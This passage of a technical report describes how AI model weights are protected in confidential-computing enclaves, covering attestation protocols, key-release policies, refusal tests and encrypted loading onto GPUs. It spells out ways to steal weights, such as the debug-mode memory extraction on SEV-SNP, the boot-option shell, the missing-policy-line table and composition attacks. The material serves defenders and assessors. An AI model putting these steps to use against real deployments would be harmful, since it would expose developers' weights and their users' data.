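The researchers first reported the problem to a vendor in October 2025. Cocos AI published an advisory in March 2026. In *Beyond the Identity Crisis*, Oina and Miladinovic later announced a redesign that they say reaches level 2. In August, Cocos AI published two more advisories about attestation during the handshake, both rated 9.1.

Other projects stopped using the approach. In July, the Confidential Computing Consortium's project archived its vulnerable code, and the IETF draft was withdrawn. The software company Privasys moved to attestation after the handshake in September. Edgeless Systems published one advisory in July and a more serious one in August, but Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, who found the flaw, still listed Contrast and Meta's system as vulnerable in September. That list is their own assessment in a working draft. The vendors' advisories are stronger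 evidence that the flaw is real, and the research conference ESORICS 2026 accepted the underlying paper after peer review.

The people who found the relay attack prefer to fix it by finishing the TLS handshake first and attesting afterwards. Their message to the IETF's TLS group, *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems*, explains that the attestation should include an exporter, a value that each end computes from the connection's secrets. An attacker in the middle has one connection to the client and another to the enclave, so the two exporters differ and the client can detect the relay. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) also ties each attestation to the current connection, and a separate check establishes whose service it is.

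Attesting after the handshake lets some data flow before the client knows what is running at the other end. This is a drawback for a general-purpose connection but hardly matters for key release, because the broker can wait for attestation before sending the key. Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, recommends attesting before provisioning secrets. He works for Anjuna, which sells software built this way, but the order makes sense for a key broker regardless.

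#### Keys encrypted directly to an attested public key

The formal analysis covers TLS connections in which the enclave is the server. It doesn't model the seven-step exchange, where the broker encrypts the data key directly to a public key in the attestation, but the attacks it describes suggest how secure that exchange would be.

An attacker couldn't get the data key just by forwarding messages. They could pass the broker's nonce to the genuine enclave and return its attestation, but the broker would encrypt the data key to the enclave's public key, so only the enclave could decrypt it. This is the main advantage of AWS KMS and Trustee encrypting their replies this way, even when they also use TLS.

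Anyone who steals the private key can still decrypt the reply. But an attacker who can read the private key from the enclave's memory can probably read the data key there too once it arrives, since the enclave needs that key to decrypt the weights. The added risk comes from private keys that leak in other ways, such as when they are generated from predictable random numbers or when a program uses one key pair for months. Generating a new key pair for each request limits the second problem, but only if the enclave erases the old one.

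Direct encryption doesn't prevent diversion, because the broker would also encrypt the data key to an enclave on the attacker's own server. To stop this, the company has to release keys only to machines it recognises, for example by their chip identifiers.

### Encrypting the secret in advance

All these exchanges need a broker that is online when the enclave starts. Jegan and colleagues designed Bellerophon to work without one. The user encrypts the program and its secrets, which could include a data key, before sending them to the server. The server can decrypt them only if it has genuine hardware and has loaded the right program.

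This requires a decryption key from the chip's manufacturer on each server. The scheme uses hierarchical identity-based encryption, which lets anyone calculate a machine's public key from its identity and one set of public values from the manufacturer. The identity includes the chip, its firmware version, the cloud provider and the current time period. The process works like this:

1. The user encrypts the program and its secrets with a new symmetric key and adds a small unencrypted loader.
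2. The user hashes the loader and the encrypted program, then encrypts the symmetric key and the hash to the server's public key.
3. The host starts the loader in an enclave. The loader contacts a decryption enclave, which the manufacturer wrote and signed.
4. The decryption enclave opens the user's message and compares the hash with the measurement of the enclave that contacted it.
5. If they match, it gives the loader the symmetric key, and the loader decrypts and starts the program.

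If the host changes the program, the hashes don't match. If the server runs a different firmware version, it doesn't have the right decryption key. The encryption therefore includes the check that a broker would make when releasing the key.

#### Measured latency

Jegan and colleagues built a prototype on Intel SGX and tested it on small desktop computers. For a 40 MB program, decryption took 25 milliseconds and the complete launch took 365 milliseconds. Ordinary attestation, including creating the enclave, took 580 milliseconds with no network delay, plus about 160 milliseconds for every 10 milliseconds of network delay.

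The paper reports a 94 percent reduction in startup latency at a network delay of 10 milliseconds, but that figure appears to exclude the time needed to create the enclave. The whole launch took 365 milliseconds, compared with about 740, a reduction of roughly half. That comparison used Intel's EPID, an older attestation method that is deprecated and can need twice as many network messages as its successor. A test with the newer method ran short programs in an enclave that was already running. Bellerophon took 27 milliseconds in that test, compared with 132 milliseconds plus eight network delays, or 212 milliseconds if each delay was 10 milliseconds.

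These savings matter for a cloud function that runs for a fraction of a second, but very little for the example model, which needs several minutes just to copy its terabyte of weights. A model developer benefits more from the server's ability to start without contacting anyone. A customer could run the model at a site with no internet connection, and the developer wouldn't have to keep a key broker online.

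#### What the broker was doing

Without a broker, nobody can refuse to release a key when a server requests it. The company can't change the policy for a package it has already encrypted, so if it finds a bug in the program, the server can still decrypt the old package until its decryption keys expire. Bellerophon periodically replaces those keys and destroys the old ones, but it can re-encrypt stored packages for the next period so that they keep working. The paper suggests limiting these renewals. A dishonest host can also take a server offline to prevent its keys from being replaced, which gives the host more time to attack the current key.

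Bellerophon requires more trust in the chip's manufacturer than ordinary attestation does. In ordinary attestation, a dishonest manufacturer could certify a fake enclave, but the enclave would then have to request the key from the broker, which would log the request. In Bellerophon, the manufacturer holds a master key from which it can derive every server's decryption key. The manufacturer, or anyone who stole the master key, could open a recorded package without contacting the company or leaving a trace in its logs. Jegan and colleagues assume that the manufacturer is honest and doesn't collude with the cloud provider. They also rely on a tamper-proof TPM in each server to store the decryption keys.

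In return, the design needs much less trusted software. It has about 38,600 lines of code, while Intel's SGX attestation software has 74,418, not counting the secret manager that the user adds. It runs on existing server hardware, but a company can't adopt it alone, because the manufacturer would have to issue the decryption keys and sign the new enclaves.

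## Writing the release policy and testing that it refuses

A key broker can check every attestation correctly and still give the data key to the wrong enclave if its release policy is too loose. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry group for open AI-agent software, points out that attestation doesn't prove that the policy is right. Whoever writes the policy has to anticipate everything the host could change.

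In NVIDIA's design, the server operator configures the firmware, the host's operating system, the GPU's mode and the software that launches the enclave, so most lines of the policy check a setting that an untrusted party chose. The model's developer decides which measurements to approve, and a key-release authority keeps the reference values, the known-good values that the verifier compares with the evidence.

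### What the policy has to pin

The policy needs the measurement of the exact enclave image, and that value should come from a build of the audited source code. Copying the measurement from the enclave's first attestation on the rented server would approve whatever program the host started.

The image measurement may not cover the boot parameters. On Intel TDX, the main measurement covers the virtual machine's initial firmware, and separate registers record the operating-system kernel and its startup options. A policy that checks only the main measurement therefore accepts any kernel with any startup options. One of those options can make Linux start a command shell instead of the usual first program. If that shell takes its input from the host's virtual console, an administrator can type commands inside the enclave.

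Debug mode also needs its own line. SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP report it in a separate field from the measurement, so an audited program started in debug mode still has the right measurement. (AWS Nitro replaces the measurements with zeros in debug mode, so a policy that requires the real values refuses such an enclave automatically.)

The policy should set a minimum TCB version for firmware. AMD reports separate patch numbers for parts such as the boot loader and the microcode, packed into one 64-bit value. The broker has to compare each part with its own minimum. If it compares the packed values as single numbers, an old boot loader can pass because the microcode is new. If the provider's patches are out of date, as Li and colleagues found, the company can wait for an update or accept a known weakness, and the policy should record which it chose.

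The GPU has to be in its confidential mode and run approved firmware. NVIDIA's GPUs also have a developer-tools version of that mode, which behaves similarly but relaxes the protections, so the policy has to exclude it.

The policy must also specify the model version, because the program's measurement doesn't identify the model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a generic loader that can run many models. With such a loader, every model server in the company may have the same measurement, so the policy has to tie each data key to one model and version. The broker can also send the expected hash of the model's files along with the key. Because this hash comes from a source outside the host's control, the enclave can use it to reject version 6 when it should load version 7.

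Finally, the policy should identify the caller and the server. It might release the key to the hospital's production service but not to a developer's test system that runs the same image. A list of approved chip identifiers keeps the key away from a genuine server in an attacker's laboratory.

### An example policy and what happens without each line

The policy below is for the hospital's service. It assumes the verifier has already checked the attestation's signature, its nonce and the hash of the enclave's public key.

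```
Release the data key for "model A, version 7" only if ALL are true:

1  image measurement    = 9f3c...e1
2  boot measurement     = 47ab...0c
3  debug mode           = off
4  each firmware part   >= its own minimum patch level
5  GPU                  = confidential mode, developer tools off,
                          firmware on the approved list
6  chip identifier      is on the company's list of servers
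7  caller               = "hospital summaries, production"

Send the hash of version 7's files with the key.
If a check fails or a value is missing, refuse and log the reason.
```

Removing any one line lets a particular kind of wrong enclave get the key:

| Missing line | Who gets the key | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Any approved enclave, for any model | A server for a cheap public model decrypts the company's best one |
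| 1. Image | Any program started with the approved boot settings | The program prints the key |
| 2. Boot | The audited image with different startup options | An administrator opens a shell inside the enclave |
| 3. Debug | The audited program in debug mode | The host reads the enclave's memory |
| 4. Firmware | The audited program on unpatched firmware | The host exploits a published flaw |
| 5. GPU | The audited program with an unprotected GPU | The host reads the weights from the GPU |
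| 6. Chip | The audited program on an attacker's own server | The attacker takes the chip apart |
| 7. Caller | A test system that runs the same image | Anyone with access to the test system can use the model |

The debug line shows how little an attacker may need. Suppose the company forgets it on an SEV-SNP server:

1. The host's administrator starts the audited image with a launch setting that permits debugging.
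2. The hardware signs an attestation with the correct measurement. The debug permission appears in another field.
3. The broker checks the other six lines, which all match, and encrypts the data key to the enclave.
4. The audited program decrypts the data key as usual.
5. The administrator asks the processor's firmware to decrypt the enclave's memory. The launch settings allow this, so the firmware complies, and the administrator copies the 32 bytes.

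The attack works because the broker never checked the attestation field that indicated the problem. It exploits no flaw in the hardware or the program.

The last line of the policy matters as much as the numbered ones. If the company had written line 5 as "refuse if the GPU's confidential mode is off", an enclave that sent no GPU evidence would pass, because nothing would show that the mode was off. Each condition should therefore require evidence of an acceptable value.

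Updates can weaken even a carefully written policy. While the company replaces version 1.2 of its program with version 1.3, the policy may have to accept both measurements. Until someone removes the old measurement, the host can choose which version to start, so the policy protects the key only as well as the less secure version does.

### When the approved program leaks

A measurement identifies a program but doesn't show whether the program is safe. NVIDIA says its architecture doesn't protect against a malicious image from the model's provider, vulnerable code in the program that runs the model, or an application that logs the data it handles. An attestation would be genuine in all three cases.

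Ordinary mistakes can expose a key too. A program might write its memory to the host's disk when it crashes, or include its settings in an error report. It might also read a configuration file that the hardware never measured. An attacker could then edit that file to make the program load a plug-in from the host's disk, without changing the measurement. An auditor therefore has to trace every way data can leave the enclave and every input from the host that can change how the program behaves.

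A generic loader makes this work more worthwhile. Pattern Labs and Anthropic expect that a well-designed one might not need frequent changes, so one thorough audit could serve many models. The loader can't contain secrets, because its image is normally unencrypted and anyone with a copy can reverse-engineer it. The company therefore loses little by showing it to an auditor.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that the model's owner and the provider jointly own the source code or publish it, so that every party can inspect it. NVIDIA argues that in practice the parties don't need unrestricted access to each other's source. They can agree on signed software, measured builds, permitted network connections and logging rules, and keep source review for deployments that need high assurance. NVIDIA's approach is easier to negotiate, but a signature only shows who approved a program. RAND's level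 4 requires audited code, so a company that claims that level needs source review.

#### From audited source to measured program

The hardware measures the built image, which may not match the source the auditor read. An attacker who takes over the build machine can insert a few lines that copy the key, leaving the source untouched. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call the build environment an "extremely fruitful target" for this reason. They also point out that the problem can exist without an attack. If the cloud provider builds the program, the model's owner can't be sure the provider added nothing.

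Their preferred answers include a reproducible build, in which the same source always produces exactly the same file. For the company's enclave it would work like this:

1. The company gives the auditor the source code and a list of the exact compiler and library versions.
2. The company and the auditor each build the enclave image on their own machines.
3. Each calculates the measurement that the hardware should report.
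4. If the two match, the company puts that measurement in line 1 of its policy.

To connect the code that the auditor read to the attestation that the broker receives, every stage of the build must be reproducible. A typical build compiles the program, puts it in a container image (a package with the files it needs) and converts that into an enclave image. Because the hash covers the whole image, a single timestamp added at the second stage changes the measurement. Other common causes of mismatches are files stored in a different order and libraries downloaded at whatever version is current that day.

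Matching builds don't prove that the tools are clean. If the company and the auditor use the same infected compiler, they will get identical infected programs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 talk from the Black Hat security conference that showed enclave build tools came from the vendor's website over an unencrypted connection. An attacker on the network could have added malware to the tools. Builders should check each tool against a hash from a separate trusted source, and an auditor should ask where that hash came from.

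Without a reproducible build, a reviewer can compile the source and compare the result with the published program, using a binary-analysis tool such as BinDiff. This takes more judgement, because the reviewer has to decide which differences are harmless. A company can also use an enclave program that an outside group has built and checked, but then it needs to verify that group's evidence.

#### Less code and fewer builders

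Everything in the image is inside the boundary, including the language interpreter and libraries that the company didn't write. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise starting from an empty container, adding only the libraries the program needs and auditing those. Leaving out a command shell, for instance, gives an intruder fewer tools.

Running a large model on GPUs takes a lot of software, and few companies could audit all of it line by line. One way to limit the damage from a bug is to put the data key in a small separate program, which decrypts the weights, passes them on and erases the key. A bug in the larger program could still expose the weights, but the attacker would have to get a terabyte out through the guarded exit instead of a 32-byte key.

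The build machine needs controls like those on the KMS. The company can require two people to approve changes to the build instructions, and add a measurement to the policy only after two machines with different administrators have both produced it. An attacker would then have to compromise both machines, or something they share.

### Two pods on the same node

The policy assumes that the image measurement identifies the program requesting the key. This is often false on Kubernetes, a system for running containers on many machines. Kubernetes runs containers in small groups called pods, on machines called nodes. A set of services called the control plane assigns each pod to a node.

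Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes the problem in the firm's system, c8s. Each c8s node is a confidential virtual machine, and the hardware measures it when it starts. The measurement includes kubelet, the program that manages containers on the node, but not the containers themselves, because nobody knows at launch which ones the node will run. Two pods on the same node therefore have the same attestation, even if one runs the audited model server and the other runs a program that prints keys.

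An attacker who controlled the control plane could steal the company's data key by starting their own pod on an approved node and asking the broker for the key. The node's measurement would match the policy, so a broker that checked only the measurement would release the key.

Ordinary Kubernetes gives each pod an identity, called a service account, which the pod presents when it asks for a secret. The control plane issues these identities, so it could give the model server's identity to the attacker's pod. Because c8s treats the control plane as hostile, it needs an identity based on the code itself. Confidential AI describes two further obstacles.

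One obstacle is the interface through which kubelet starts containers. It creates containers one at a time and doesn't receive the pod's full definition. It does group them into what it calls pod sandboxes, so the statement in Confidential AI that it has "no concept of a pod" is slightly too strong. The other obstacle is the order in which containers start. The container that fetches the key starts before the container that will use it, so the broker has to decide about a program that isn't running yet.

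According to Confidential AI, c8s ties a key to one container image and its startup arguments. Its example identifies the image by its hash, followed by the argument "--model=/weights". A name such as "latest" wouldn't be enough, because someone could later attach it to another image. The arguments matter because different ones might make the same program save its output elsewhere or open a debugging port. A pod with a different image or different arguments receives the encrypted weights but no key.

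The attestation can carry such an identity in its report data, the same field that holds the hash of an enclave's public key. The hardware signs this field without interpreting it, so the measured software on the node must identify which container is making the request and prevent containers from filling in the field themselves. If an attacker's container escaped its isolation and took over that software, it could claim any identity on the node.

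This is the firm's own account of its product, though it links to the source code. An assessor can test the main claim by starting two pods on the same node, identical except for one argument, and checking that only the approved pod gets the key.

Running each pod in its own confidential virtual machine, as Confidential Containers does, keeps other pods out of the enclave. But the virtual machine's image is usually generic, so the policy still has to identify the container that runs in it.

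### Tests that should fail

A successful key release shows that the approved enclave can get the key. To find out whether anything else can, an assessor has to make requests that the broker should refuse. The tests should use a separate key and worthless weights, because if the broker wrongly releases the key, whatever that key protects is exposed.

| Test | What the assessor does | Expected refusal |
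|---|---|---|
| Altered image | Changes one harmless byte and rebuilds the image | The broker doesn't recognise the measurement |
| Altered startup | Starts the approved image with one extra option or argument | The broker rejects the boot measurement or container identity |
| Replayed evidence | Records a valid attestation and sends it in reply to a new nonce | The verifier finds the wrong nonce |
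| Debug enclave | Starts the approved image with debugging on | The broker rejects debug mode, even if the measurement is right |
| Outdated firmware | Makes the server report an older patch level | The broker finds a part below its minimum |
| GPU outside confidential mode | Turns the mode off, then tries developer tools, then sends no GPU evidence | The broker refuses all three requests |
| Unknown server | Runs the approved image on genuine hardware that isn't on the list | The broker rejects the chip identifier |
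| Policy edited by one administrator | Uses one administrator's account to add a caller, then to switch off the approval rule | The KMS rejects both edits and raises an alarm |

The assessor should change one thing at a time and read the reason for each refusal in the broker's log. If a debug enclave also has an altered image, the broker will refuse it because of the image, and the test won't show whether the debug line works. The approved enclave should also request the key before and after each test, because a broker that has crashed refuses everything and would otherwise pass every refusal test.

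On SEV-SNP, the assessor can run the firmware test without installing old firmware, because the host can make attestations report an older patch level. On other hardware, the assessor can set the minimum in a test copy of the policy higher than the server's current level. That tests the comparison but not the minimum in the real policy, so someone has to read the real policy to check that number.

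The administrator test is stricter than some products' guarantees, since a system can follow NVIDIA's design and still let one person edit a key's policy. The company should run the test by attempting a harmless edit to the test key's policy on the live KMS, because a practice system may have different account permissions.

### Searching for a planted key

These tests show whether the broker refuses bad requests, but not whether the approved program leaks the key after receiving it. To look for leaks, an assessor can create a test key, release it to the approved enclave and search for the key's 32 bytes everywhere the host can read, including memory, disks, crash reports, system logs and recorded network traffic.

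The search should cover the key in raw, hexadecimal and base64 form. It should also cover the file keys that the enclave derives from it, since each decrypts part of the model. A recognisable pattern planted in the worthless weights can reveal leaks of the weights themselves. During the search, the assessor should crash the program, fill its memory and send it malformed requests, because errors often produce the logs and memory dumps in which keys turn up.

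Any match is strong evidence of a leak. A terabyte of memory has about 2^40 positions where a match could begin, so the chance of finding a random 256-bit key by coincidence is about 1 in 2^216.

Finding nothing is much weaker evidence. Suppose a bug leaves the key in the host's memory for one second after each start, and the assessor takes a snapshot at a random moment in a ten-minute test. The snapshot has a 1 in 600 chance of catching the key, and even 20 random snapshots would have only about a 3 percent chance. The program could also leak the key in a form that the search doesn't recognise, such as compressed, split into pieces or encrypted under a key that an attacker knows. A malicious program could wait until the assessor has left before leaking the key.

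The assessor can at least check that the search works. It should find the test key when the key is in an ordinary program on the host, and when the enclave's program runs in an ordinary virtual machine with memory encryption off. If it misses the key in either case, an empty result from the real enclave is not evidence that the key is protected.

### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026 OPAQUE, a confidential-computing company, published a proposed standard for release conditions called the Weight Custody Manifest. The standard is for developers whose models run on customers' infrastructure, where a contract may limit how the customer uses the weights but the developer cannot enforce those limits technically. According to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, OPAQUE released a developer preview of the specification, a Python software kit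 and a public suite of 91 tests.

The developer approves a set of conditions by signing them, and the weights stay encrypted until the customer's system proves that it meets them. The key broker follows the steps described earlier, starting with a single-use challenge, and also checks for revoked certificates.

The manifest calls for GPU attestation only "where required". A developer who omits that requirement for a model that runs on a GPU makes the same mistake as one who omits line 5 of the example policy.

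Developers can also withdraw access if conditions change. This stops an enclave that is already running only if the audited program regularly checks that it still has permission, and shuts down when permission is withdrawn or the host blocks the check.

NVIDIA's architecture already aims to hide weights from the customers who host them. OPAQUE's Imran Siddique therefore overstates the difference between the manifest and existing confidential AI when he says that existing systems protect customers from the model, whereas "WCM protects the model from the customer". A shared manifest could still be useful if many brokers adopted it, because a developer could write its conditions once and use them with each customer.

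#### Ninety-one passes on synthetic evidence

The test suite has 91 cases, with 32 at the first level, 37 at the second, 12 at the third and 10 at the fourth. Help Net Security reports that all of them pass when a user runs the suite, and that they test the protocol's logic against synthetic certificate roots. A certificate root is the key that a verifier ultimately trusts, and for a real server it belongs to the chip's manufacturer. With a synthetic root, the test software takes the manufacturer's place and certifies evidence that no chip produced.

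Such tests can find mistakes in the broker's code, like accepting an expired challenge. But they would give the same results if the server had no confidential hardware, so they can't show that a real processor isolates the enclave's memory, or that the company's server has the right firmware and settings. The suite also skips cryptographic verification of GPU evidence, so a broker that never checked a GPU's signature could pass all 91 cases.

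OPAQUE's public demonstration is further still from a real deployment. It runs the broker and the program requesting the key in one ordinary Python process, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. An assessor should check that none of the demonstration's settings are in production. If a live broker still trusted a synthetic root, anyone with that root's private key could forge evidence of an enclave that satisfied the entire policy. The assessor can add a test that sends the live broker evidence signed under the synthetic root and checks that the broker refuses to release the key.

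OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on real hardware, using an NVIDIA H100 GPU and separate AMD and Intel confidential servers hosted on Azure and Google Cloud. This is better evidence than the 91 passes, but it is the vendor's own claim. An assessor should ask whether any single run combined processor and GPU evidence in one release decision. OPAQUE also reports that two independent builds of its software kit produced identical output across 5,948 files, which supports its claim to reproducible builds, though both builds could contain the same bugs. A developer still has to repeat the refusal tests on the machine that will hold the weights.

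Even tests on real hardware can't rule out a stolen attestation key. Help Net Security notes that a valid signature doesn't show whether the key is still inside the chip or an attacker has extracted it. The list of chip identifiers helps if the key came from a server the attacker bought, because that server isn't on the list. If the key came from one of the company's approved servers, the attacker can forge an attestation that passes every check in the policy.

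## Getting decrypted weights to the accelerator

Once the enclave has its data key, it can decrypt the weights, but a large model runs on GPUs or other accelerators, not on the processor that holds the enclave. The weights usually reach the accelerators over PCIe, the bus that connects a processor to its devices. The host controls that bus, so if the enclave sent decrypted weights across it, the host could copy them all without obtaining the key.

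There are two ways to close this gap. A CPU enclave can decrypt the weights and re-encrypt them for the GPU, using a temporary key the two have agreed on. Alternatively, the company can release the data key to the accelerator itself, so the CPU never handles unencrypted weights. NVIDIA's current GPUs rely on the CPU enclave, while accelerator-only decryption exists mainly in research designs and a draft standard.

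### Decrypting in the CPU enclave

Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe how this works on two generations of NVIDIA hardware, Hopper and the newer Blackwell. Both need a processor with Intel TDX or AMD SEV, and NVIDIA recommends SEV-SNP. The enclave blocks devices from its memory by default, so the GPU can't simply fetch the weights. Loading goes like this:

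1. NVIDIA's driver, which runs inside the enclave, opens a session with the GPU's firmware. They perform a Diffie-Hellman exchange, in which each side combines its own secret with a value from the other and both arrive at the same session key. The host sees the exchanged values but can't work out the key from them.
2. The enclave checks the GPU's attestation (which the key broker may also require before it releases the data key).
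3. The enclave decrypts a chunk of the weights.
4. The driver encrypts the chunk again under the session key, using AES-GCM, and puts it in a bounce buffer, an area of memory that both the host and the GPU can read.
5. The GPU copies the chunk, checks its tag and decrypts it into protected memory.

Each end counts the messages and uses its own count as the nonce. If the host resends an old chunk, the GPU's count no longer matches the nonce used to encrypt that chunk, so the check fails.

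| Key | Who generates it | How long it lives |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation keys of the processor and GPU | They come from secrets put in each chip at manufacture | The life of the chip, though AMD's key changes with the firmware version |
| Enclave memory key | The processor | One run of the enclave |
| Key-release pair | The enclave | One request to the broker |
| Wrapping key | The KMS | Until the company replaces it |
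| Data key | The enclave, or the model's developer in NVIDIA's design | As long as the company keeps that encrypted copy |
| File keys | The enclave derives them from the data key | One load |
| Diffie-Hellman secrets | The driver and the GPU's firmware, one each | The key exchange |
| CPU–GPU session key | The driver and the GPU's firmware compute it together | Until the software replaces it, the virtual machine closes or the GPU resets |
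| NVLink keys (Blackwell) | The white paper doesn't specify | The white paper doesn't specify |

The GPU never receives the data key. The enclave can erase its copy of the key after loading the weights, but the GPU needs the weights decrypted for as long as it runs the model, so a thief who can read GPU memory can steal them without any key.

The session key is also nearly as sensitive as the data key. The host can record all traffic through the bounce buffers during a load, and anyone who later obtained the session key could decrypt the entire model from that recording. If the session key comes from an ordinary Diffie-Hellman exchange, the recording carries the same long-term quantum risk as a recording of the model's first transfer into the enclave.

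Nertney and Mandakolathur write that NVIDIA's software automatically replaces the session key before the nonces run out. There are 2⁹⁶ nonces, so the practical reason to change the key is to limit how much traffic one stolen key exposes. NVIDIA's release notes for its 580-series software listed key rotation as not yet supported in a single-GPU Blackwell mode, so a builder should check the notes for the exact GPU and driver.

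### What the hardware encrypts

| Location | Hopper | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| GPU memory | The GPU blocks the host from a protected region | The GPU blocks the host. One single-GPU mode also encrypts traffic to external video memory |
| PCIe | AES-GCM through bounce buffers | The same, or encryption built into the link if the processor supports it |
| NVLink between GPUs | No encryption in the eight-GPU mode | Encryption among up to eight GPUs |

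Blocking access to memory and encrypting its contents are different protections. A firewall on a Hopper GPU stops the host and other GPUs from reading the protected region, and the GPU works on the data there at full speed. The white paper doesn't state whether the high-bandwidth memory is encrypted, so an assessor should assume that someone who could physically tap it could read the weights.

Built-in PCIe encryption removes the bounce buffers and the extra copying, but the GPU, the processor and any PCIe switch between them must all support it. The white paper is inconsistent about whether it is available yet. One passage presents it as an alternative on compatible Blackwell systems, and another describes it as a future feature.

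The example one-terabyte model is several times larger than the memory of any one of these GPUs, so the company has to split it among them. The GPUs exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs. While the model answers questions, NVLink carries mostly intermediate results. These contain the hospital's data in processed form, and enough of them could also reveal something about the weights. The weights themselves may cross NVLink during training or when one GPU copies its part of the model to another.

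NVIDIA removed NVLink encryption from Hopper's eight-GPU mode to improve performance. A reply on its developer forum, in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, confirms that a physical attacker could read the traffic, but adds that equipment for decoding a proprietary link may be hard to get. That would stop most thieves, but it is little reassurance against the intelligence agencies that RAND's level 4 covers. On Blackwell, dedicated circuits encrypt the links at close to full speed, according to another forum reply in *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*.

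For the later Vera Rubin NVL72, NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises one security domain covering 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the connections between them. If the hardware performs as advertised, a company could run a model that needs more than eight GPUs entirely inside that domain.

In confidential mode, Hopper and Blackwell also disable the JTAG debugging port and restrict the baseboard management controller, a small computer that technicians use to manage servers remotely, to basic health information. NVIDIA aims to resist "basic" physical attacks, such as a probe on the PCIe bus or the server's memory, but not sophisticated ones. Researchers have since tested whether server memory resists such probes, as the next section describes.

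#### Accelerators with no confidential mode

Some accelerators can't join an enclave. Anthropic has been working on a design for them in which a small trusted program, the loader, runs in its own virtual machine, decrypts the weights, and passes them to the accelerator. The rest of the inference software interacts only with a "virtual accelerator" that accepts signed programs and returns encrypted results, so engineers can change that software often without putting the weights at risk.

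The weights still cross to an accelerator that can't prove its own state or decrypt them. In 2025 Anthropic wrote that in the meantime it would rely on its compute providers to secure the data centre and the hypervisor. The design protects well against a break-in to the inference software but not against a dishonest provider, the adversary the company in the example most wants to exclude. For this reason, Anthropic asked chip designers to build accelerators with a root of trust, the hardware that attestation depends on.

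### The cost in speed

NVIDIA tested the same server with confidential mode on and off. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Khan, Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports the same comparison on one host with an earlier Blackwell GPU.

| Source | Hardware | Workload | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | HGX B300, Intel TDX | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B with 8-bit weights, 1,024-token prompts and answers | 2.0–7.5% |
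| NVIDIA | HGX B300, Intel TDX | Same model, 8,192-token prompts and 1,024-token answers | 1.0–3.6% |
| Khan and colleagues | B200, Intel TDX | Language-model inference, well configured | About 1–3% |
| Khan and colleagues | B200, Intel TDX | Language-model inference, standard software settings | 30–40% |

Both teams have a commercial interest (Khan and colleagues work for Confidential.ai). NVIDIA's summary cites "up to 98%" of normal performance, but its worst result was 92.5 percent. NVIDIA also promises figures for the time to the first token, the delay a user notices most, but the table in its post doesn't include them.

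The 30 to 40 percent loss is the more useful warning. A company that lost that much would need 43 to 67 percent more GPUs to serve the same traffic, and Khan and colleagues attribute the loss to avoidable settings. They find two kinds of overhead. One is fixed for each operation that the processor sends to the GPU, so it matters less when each operation covers more requests. The other grows with the share of time that the GPUs spend exchanging encrypted data over NVLink.

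NVIDIA's results only partly match that explanation. With short prompts, the loss rose from 2.0 percent at 4 simultaneous requests to 7.5 percent at 128, although larger batches should have made the fixed overhead a smaller share of the total. It then fell to 4.6 percent at 256. More NVLink traffic might explain the rise, but NVIDIA's figures don't separate the two effects. A company should measure the loss with its own model and level of traffic.

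Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, found little slowdown inside the GPU and focused on PCIe transfers as the bottleneck. Those transfers matter most when a server starts.

#### Loading a terabyte

NVIDIA's post warns that confidential mode reduces the bandwidth from processor to GPU, but gives no figure for the encrypted rate. A builder can measure that rate and divide the model's size by it to calculate the loading time. A terabyte would take 200 seconds at an assumed total rate of 5 GB per second, or 20 seconds at 50 GB per second.

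Eight GPUs can each receive an eighth of the model over their own connections, but with bounce buffers the same enclave has to decrypt every chunk with the file key and then encrypt it again for transfer. The total transfer rate may therefore be less than eight times the rate of one connection.

The network may slow the restart more than the encrypted link to the GPUs does. A 10-gigabit-per-second network connection takes 800 seconds to deliver the weights. Encrypted transfer to the GPUs can happen at the same time, so it delays the load only if it is slower than the network.

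### Decrypting only in the accelerator

Thiergart and colleagues, in their draft standard for RAND's level 5, want the accelerator to protect the weights even if an attacker controls the whole host. They object that Blackwell depends on a CPU enclave to isolate its memory and verify its code. If an attacker breaks the enclave, the data key, the session key and the decrypted weights are exposed, because they all pass through it.

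Their draft instead makes the accelerator a security domain of its own. With the company's model, it would work roughly as follows:

1. The accelerator starts firmware that its manufacturer has signed, and measures it.
2. It signs an attestation with a key that the host can't reach. The company's broker checks the attestation and encrypts the data key to that accelerator.
3. The host copies the encrypted weights into the accelerator's memory.
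4. The accelerator cuts off the host's access to that memory, and only then decrypts the weights.
5. It runs signed code on them.
6. It encrypts the results, and only then lets the host read them.

The accelerator must block host access in the fourth step before it decrypts the weights in the sixth. Otherwise, the host could read the decrypted weights before the block took effect. The accelerator must also control the block itself, because the host could otherwise remove it.

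The draft specifies what to protect but leaves the lifetimes of most keys open. The table gives the lifetimes that this exchange would need.

| Key | Who generates it | How long it lives |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator's identity key | It comes from fuses set at manufacture | The life of the chip |
| Key-release pair | The accelerator | One request |
| Wrapping key | The KMS | Until the company replaces it |
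| Data key | The KMS, or an accelerator | In the accelerator, one load. The wrapped copy lasts as long as the encrypted weights |
| Keys between accelerators | The accelerators, after authenticating each other | One session |
| Key for results | The accelerator and whoever receives the results | One session |

The processor, its firmware, the guest operating system and the driver no longer need to protect any secrets, but the company has to trust more of the accelerator's firmware because it now enforces everything. To meet RAND's level 4 condition, one accelerator would have to generate the data key itself and pass it to the other accelerators after checking their attestations.

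#### When approved operations combine

Signing code isn't enough if the host still decides which operations run and when. Suppose one approved operation copies a block of memory and another encrypts a block and returns it as a result. Both are harmless in ordinary use, but a host that could run them in sequence on the weights would receive the model as if it were an ordinary result. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and report that current products have no mechanism to prevent it.

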